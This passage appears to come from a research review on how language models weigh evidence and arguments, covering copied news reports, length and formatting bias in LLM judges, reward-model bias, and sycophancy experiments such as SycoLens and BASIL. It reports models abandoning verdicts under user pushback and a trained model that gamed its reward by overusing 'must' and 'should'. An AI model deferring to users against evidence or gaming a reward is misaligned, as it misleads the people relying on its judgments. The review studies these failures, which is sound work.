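If a model can't reliably discount copies, someone can remove them before the model reads the evidence. Copies are common enough to justify this. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9 per cent closely matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 82 per cent shared a source, such as a news agency or a common owner, and the rest only contained the same standard text.

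Counting outlets is a poor substitute for removing copies. In a simulated stream of news, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied falsehood and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate sources was better but still unreliable, because one missed copy is enough to look like a second source. If a program catches each copy with a probability of 0.92, its chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57.

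Metales and colleagues therefore grouped the reports that seemed to be copies and showed the model one from each group. To catch rewritten copies, they checked what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a report were absent from an earlier one, and treated the report as a copy if the share was below 40 per cent. They tested this by inserting claims into real news articles:

| How the false claim spread | Share phi4 accepted, all reports | Share phi4 accepted, one report per group |
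|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Copies reworded by a language model | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Two sources that agreed to lie | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same program to find them. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. However, the method recognised only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, since journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

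Removing copies slightly lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted, from 0.51 to 0.49, but lowered Llama 3.2's share from 0.34 to 0.24. Repetition had been leading Llama 3.2 to accept more true claims as well as more false ones. Keeping one report per group also counts each source only once, so it discards evidence whenever the reports in a group are partly independent.

### Small models and frontier models

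Small models over-counted more often in these experiments, and their answers changed less when a note said that the evidence had a common source. The most capable models were better at handling exact copies and dependence stated in the prompt. GPT-5.5's errors with the migraine trials suggest that even a large model may not account for dependence it can recognise unless someone asks it to.

Model size may not be the main cause of the difference. Shao and colleagues let Opus and Sol reason before answering but switched this off for Haiku and Luna. When they later told the models not to show any reasoning, Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its almost exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The comparison is imperfect because they ran that test at a different time, but it suggests that having room to work through a problem matters a great deal.

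Larger models also seem more likely to over-discount when a prompt encourages it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did after the note and Opus did after the instruction to count each source once. Over-discounting can be as serious an error as over-counting. If three nurses each heard the patient ask for the truth, a model that treats them as one witness will give the listener too little confidence that she asked. A test that contains only copies can't detect this error, because a model that ignored every report after the first would get a perfect score.

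## Telling a length bias from a response to reasons

A test for length bias can fail in the same way as a test that contains only copies, because a model that never changes its mind would pass it without responding to good arguments. A useful test therefore has to show both that the model ignores length and that it responds to reasons.

### When length should make no difference

Suppose a reader has understood everything in an argument and has taken into account what they know about its source. The number of words should then make no further difference to the reader's credence, because content and source together screen off length. If K is the content, S is what the reader knows about the source and L is the length, the criterion is:

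P(L|C, K, S) / P(L|not-C, K, S) = 1

The length of an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this reader, even if it would be useful evidence to someone who hadn't read the argument. Longer arguments may still convince this reader more often, but only because they tend to contain more. The formula includes S because a speaker's decision to write at length can indicate how good the case is. A tester can rule this out by telling the reader that a coin toss decided the length.

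The criterion suggests five tests:

1. Padding should leave the credence unchanged.
2. A new reason should change the credence even if the length stays the same.
3. Repeating a reason should add nothing, and reasons that partly overlap should add less and less.
4. Refuting a premise should remove whatever that premise contributed, however many words the speaker spent on it.
5. Equally elaborate arguments for opposite verdicts should face the same standard.

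### Two versions of the case against the doctor

A short version of the argument has 17 words: "The doctor was wrong to withhold the diagnosis, because the patient had asked to hear the truth." A longer version takes 64 words to give the same reason:

"This is a very serious matter, and one that calls for the most careful thought. When we consider everything that is at stake in a case of this kind, we have to ask what really happened and what it means. The patient had asked to hear the truth. And so, when all is said and done, the doctor was wrong to withhold the diagnosis."

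Suppose again that the request has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the reader starts at 0.5. One reader weighs only the reasons. A second reader weighs them just as well, but also multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the speaker's side whenever the text is long. The table shows each reader's credence that the doctor acted wrongly:

| What the reader sees | Weighs only reasons | Also responds to length |
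|---|---|---|
| Short version | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long version | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Long version with restatements of the request instead of padding | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Long version with a new reason instead of padding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Long version, after learning that the speaker had confused her with another patient | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Equally long defence of the doctor | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The new reason, that she lost the chance to put her affairs in order, has a ratio of 2. The defence, that she had attempted suicide after an earlier diagnosis, has a ratio of 1/4.

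Padding and restatement sway the second reader, who still has a credence of 0.60 after the only reason is removed. But this reader passes the other two tests. The new reason doubles the odds for both readers, and the second reader gives the same bonus to a long accusation and a long defence. So evidence that a model responds to good reasons doesn't rule out a length bias.

Comparing opposite verdicts can reveal a different fault, which is rewarding padding only when it supports a conclusion the reader already favours. A reader with this fault who already favours the verdict that the doctor was wrong would end at 0.86 after the long accusation and 0.20 after the long defence.

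### Readers who use length as a guide to content

The criterion assumes that the reader has understood the whole argument. A reader who may have misjudged the argument also has some reason to consider its length.

Suppose half of all arguments are strong, and that 60 per cent of strong arguments and 30 per cent of weak ones are long. A reader finds an argument strong, but such judgments are sometimes mistaken. If the mistakes don't depend on length, the credence that the argument really is strong should be:

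| How often the reader's judgments are correct | Length unknown | Long argument | Short argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Length matters a good deal to a reader who is right 70 per cent of the time, but hardly at all to one who is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that responds to padding may therefore be reasonably applying a rule that usually works, even though the experiment was designed to make that rule fail.

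Length seems to be a useful guide to how much information a chatbot's answer contains. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which longer answers won comparisons mainly because they contained more information.

A tester can check whether a model is using length in this reasonable way. If it is, telling the model that a coin toss decided the length should eliminate the effect of length, and giving it more room to work through the argument should shrink the effect. The most revealing check is to ask the model separately whether the longer version contains any new reason. If it correctly answers no, but the longer version still changes its verdict, uncertainty about the content doesn't justify the change.

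### Padding and completeness

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better, and these judges often prefer the longer one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries to be close to a target length, the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won only about 57 per cent.

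This shows that much of the preference was associated with length. It doesn't show why, because a model that shortens a summary may remove facts as well as padding.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two tests to tell a length bias from a response to reasons. In the first, the padding test, one answer was a longer version of the other, with about 2.8 times as many words but no new facts. The second compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. The table gives the results for the 50 pairs in the padding test. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

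| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one in at least 88 per cent of 25 pairs. For Llama and the two Gemini models, this might reflect the same preference for length. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't favour padding, so they must have been responding to the content missing from the shortened answers.

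These judgments were about which answer was better, not how probable a conclusion was. A judge can reasonably mark an answer down for wasting the reader's time, so Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer may not be a bias. Padding still should not affect whether the judge believes the answer.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. Four of the five judges preferred answers in Markdown, which adds features such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On 30 pairs, they chose the Markdown version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. An experiment on length should therefore keep the formatting constant, because otherwise it may measure a preference for formatting instead.

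Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had a model answer a question after reading the opinions of five other models, one of which was instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers varied the length of that model's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments made the deciding model less accurate.

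A model that writes three paragraphs for a wrong answer can include a greater number of plausible reasons than one that writes a single sentence. The deciding model may therefore have responded to bad reasons whose flaws it did not detect, rather than to length. To distinguish these, the researchers would need a three-paragraph version that gives only the reason in the one-sentence version. The questions also had known answers, unlike most moral questions.

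### Reward models as a possible cause

A preference for length could come from training. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences how to score the chatbot's answers. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias, using school mathematics problems. Each problem came with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is wordy.

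All five models showed a bias, but in different directions. An older model, based on DeBERTa, often chose correct answers when they were wordy, but no more often than chance when they were concise. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and this may have produced the opposite bias.

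Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations for wordy and concise correct answers, and took the average difference as a direction that represents length. If p is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is:

h − (p · h) p

Removing the part of the activation that points along p narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without making the reward models less accurate on concise ones.

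Reward models could help explain why some judges favour padding and others don't. But a reward model's bias most directly affects how long a chatbot's own answers are. This experiment didn't test whether it also makes the chatbot more easily convinced by other people's long arguments.

### Length in the model's own turn

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, come closer to testing length in moral judgment. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user. Their method, SycoLens, replays a short conversation in which a model has judged whether someone acted wrongly, a user pushes back, and the model answers again. The effect of the pushback is the difference between how often the model changes its verdict in this conversation and in a control version without pushback. The main moral experiments cover eleven models and 240 short stories.

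In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a bare verdict, a verdict with a rationale of the model's usual length, or a verdict with a rationale twice as long. The replacement appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. The experiment therefore tests how firmly a model sticks to a verdict that seems to be its own, rather than how easily a user's long argument persuades it.

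More text made the model less likely to change its verdict even without pushback. The table covers verdicts that the model would usually reject, pooled over nine models:

| Text in the model's own turn | How often the model changed the verdict, without pushback |
|---|---|
| None (expected rate) | 79% |
| Bare verdict | 42% |
| Verdict with a rationale | 31% |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% |

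Doubling the length of the rationale made little difference. This could be because the extra text mostly repeated the same reasons, or because the effect of length levels off.

A rationale only slightly reduced the effect of pushback. When a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, the reduction averaged 3.1 percentage points. That opinion had little effect on four of the nine models even when the verdict came without a rationale. In the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points.

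Huang and Zhang then replaced the rationale with filler of the same length that described careful deliberation but gave no argument. In the four Anthropic models they tested with it, the filler protected the verdict almost as well as the rationale did (a difference of 2.2 points), so most of the protection didn't depend on the argument.

The protection may not have depended purely on length either. "I have thought about this carefully" gives no reason for a verdict, but it suggests that the source is reliable. Removing such claims from the filler reduced protection by 10 points when the user disputed the answer mildly, but made no clear difference when the user gave a confident opinion. The argument clearly added protection only for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rationale outperformed filler without such claims by 14.2 points against one kind of pushback and 6.5 against the other.

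Content mattered more in an arithmetic task, where the model could check the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's turn contained only a correct result and verdict, pushback made it abandon the verdict 17 to 32 percentage points more often. When the turn contained a full correct derivation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. A faulty derivation also made Sonnet less likely to abandon the wrong answer it led to, but the effect was weaker. Under two kinds of dispute, Sonnet abandoned the faulty derivation's answer in 57 and 38 per cent of replies, and the correct derivation's answer in 6 and 4 per cent. On new problems, however, the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer clear.

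SycoLens also shows why verdicts are a poor measure of bias. When Claude Sonnet 5's own answers to a story were fairly evenly divided, a fairly confident opinion changed its verdict 92 percentage points more often than no pushback did. Across all stories, the difference was 26 points. As with the copied reports, verdicts can exaggerate or hide a change in credence, so a test for length bias should ask for probabilities and compare the changes in log-odds.

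### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Once a large language model (LLM) has stated probabilities, a tester can check whether they are consistent with one another. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use this check in *BASIL* (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs) to distinguish sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind.

The researchers ask a model how probable a conclusion is before any evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the credence the model should have after learning the evidence. The model's Bayesian error is the difference between that credence and the one it actually states. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works for moral questions.

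Atwell and colleagues also compare three ways of asking for the final credence. The first gives only the evidence, the second adds that a named third party believes the conclusion, and the third adds that the user believes it. Someone else's opinion can be evidence, so a model may reasonably respond to the third party's. If it responds more to the same opinion from the user, they count the difference as sycophancy.

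They tested mostly small models on moral judgments and two other tasks. On average, stating the user's belief instead of a third party's added 0.07 to Claude Haiku 4.5's log-odds (natural log), enough to raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.52. For the very small Llama 3.2 1B, it added 1.16, enough to raise 0.5 to 0.76.

The user's opinion sometimes reduced a model's Bayesian error. If a model has updated too little on the evidence, shifting toward the user's opinion can bring it closer to the right credence by accident.

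Padding could also eliminate a model's Bayesian error. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that the doctor acted wrongly, and considers the patient's request four times as probable if the doctor did. By these figures, the request should raise its credence to 0.8. If the model states 0.7 after the short version of the argument and 0.8 after the padded one, padding has eliminated the error. But both versions contain the same reason, so the increase is still a length bias.

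Padding might also distort the model's estimates of the likelihoods. If the model considered the request six times as probable after reading the long version, a credence of 0.86 would be consistent with that estimate. A tester should therefore ask for the likelihoods once, using a plain statement of the reason, and apply them to both versions. BASIL checks whether a model's probabilities are coherent, while the padding test checks whether the model responds to something irrelevant.

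Training can reduce one bias and increase another. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers, the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its response to a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Resisting pressure and resisting reasons

Training a model to resist users may also make it resist good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model that defers to a user's false claim gives too much weight to one piece of information in its context. On this view, sycophancy is an error in the generally useful process of revising answers in response to what the model reads.

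In the experiment, four frontier models answered factual questions that came with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half were questions the model had previously answered correctly, now with a wrong answer suggested, and half were ones it had got wrong, now with the correct answer suggested.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
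|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far above Sonnet. But Opus also ignored most suggestions from sources it had reason to trust, and half of those suggestions were correct. Sonnet accepted almost all suggestions from those sources, including the wrong ones, which it had no sure way to identify.

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried to make models less sycophantic with special instructions. The instructions also made the models less willing to adopt a trustworthy source's answer, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models. In two smaller models with billions of weights, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. General abilities such as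 reading comprehension hardly changed.

Trying to remove a length bias could teach a model to disregard long messages. The model would then pass the padding test but miss the new reasons that some of those messages contain. The tests with a new reason and a refuted premise would reveal this failure.

The experiments used factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that excessive agreement with users' moral views has the same mechanism. The trade-off may therefore differ for moral arguments.

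### Framing and argument in moral judgment

In moral questions, framing may matter more than a little extra text. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers made small changes to each story, such as adding one irrelevant sentence, and checked whether the verdict changed:

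| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |

When the models judged the original stories again, they gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of them, so the small edits had little or no effect of their own. This is encouraging, but the irrelevant sentence was at most about 20 tokens long, in a post of at least 1,000 characters, and it was part of the story rather than of an argument for a verdict.

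The effect of retelling is harder to defend, because the events stayed the same. Someone who describes their own quarrel may be less reliable than an outside narrator, which could justify some difference. But many verdicts changed even when the only difference was where the instructions appeared or whether the models gave their verdict before or after their explanation. A tester should therefore use the same instructions throughout and ask about each version several times.

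Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, directly studied how models respond to moral arguments. Eight models rated their view of each of 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then read an argument for another position on the scale. When that position was one or two points from their own, they typically moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent of the way.

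A very low credence stays low even after a forceful argument, so a model that gives a distant position very little credence should seldom adopt it after one argument. This may look like a double standard even when the model holds opposing arguments to the same standard. To test whether it does, we need to compare changes in log-odds rather than distances on a scale.

Wang and Koch adjusted for the length of the arguments, and for ratings of qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness, in case these explained the effect of distance. The adjustment changed the effect by only 3 to 19 per cent, so the distant arguments were not less effective simply because they were shorter or worse. The adjustment doesn't measure how much a longer argument for the same position would have moved the models.

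Some evidence about length comes from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to play the original poster and judge whether each reply had changed the poster's view. Nearly half of the posts made value judgments, including moral ones.

Of the reply features that the researchers measured, length had the strongest positive association with persuasion, for both people and language models. In their statistical model, a fixed increase in length was associated with 1.46 times the odds of persuasion for people and 1.36 times for language models. But the researchers didn't control what the longer replies contained, so the extra reasons in those replies may explain the association. As a rough sign of new content, they measured how far a reply's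 vocabulary differed from the original post's. Replies with more new vocabulary tended to be more persuasive to people but less persuasive to language models.

This doesn't prove that models ignore new reasons, because a reply can give a new reason in familiar words or use new words to change the subject. The models were also predicting how a forum user would respond, and their predictions agreed only slightly with what the real users had done.

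Penalizing length is not enough to make a model respond to reasons. In De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet's *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels, judged which of its own arguments were better and learned from the results. The reward included a penalty for arguments longer than the others in the same group.

The model became more consistent. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict on difficult dilemmas in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3. But it still sided with both parties to the same conflict about as often as before (44 per cent, compared with 45), and it accepted users' framing of a question slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. Length was penalized, but words such as "must" and "should" raised the reward, so the model used them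 much more often, which was another way of making its arguments sound convincing.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates how the length of a user's moral argument affects a model. SycoLens comes closest, but its filler was in the model's own turn. Ko and colleagues varied the length of other models' arguments without keeping the reasons the same, and ChangeMyView replies differ in too many other ways.

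A direct experiment would be cheap. A tester could write user messages that accuse or defend the doctor, with one, two or three reasons each, and pad some of the messages to the same greater length. After each message, the model would give its credence that the doctor acted wrongly. The tester could then fit this equation:

log-odds = a + b₁R₁ + b₂R₂ + … + gL

Each R is 1 if the message contains that reason and 0 if it doesn't. L is 1 for a long accusation, −1 for a long defence and 0 for a short message. The model meets the criterion if g is zero and each b has the right sign and roughly the right size. g would be log 1.5 for the reader who multiplied the odds by 1.5 whenever a text was long.

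The equation needs extra terms for reasons that overlap, because their effects aren't additive. It also needs separate values of g for accusations and defences, in case padding affects the model on only one side. A follow-up message that refutes one reason would show whether that reason's effect disappears. In some trials, the prompt should also state that a coin toss decided the length. If padding affects the model only when the prompt omits this, the model may be using length as a reasonable guide to quality.
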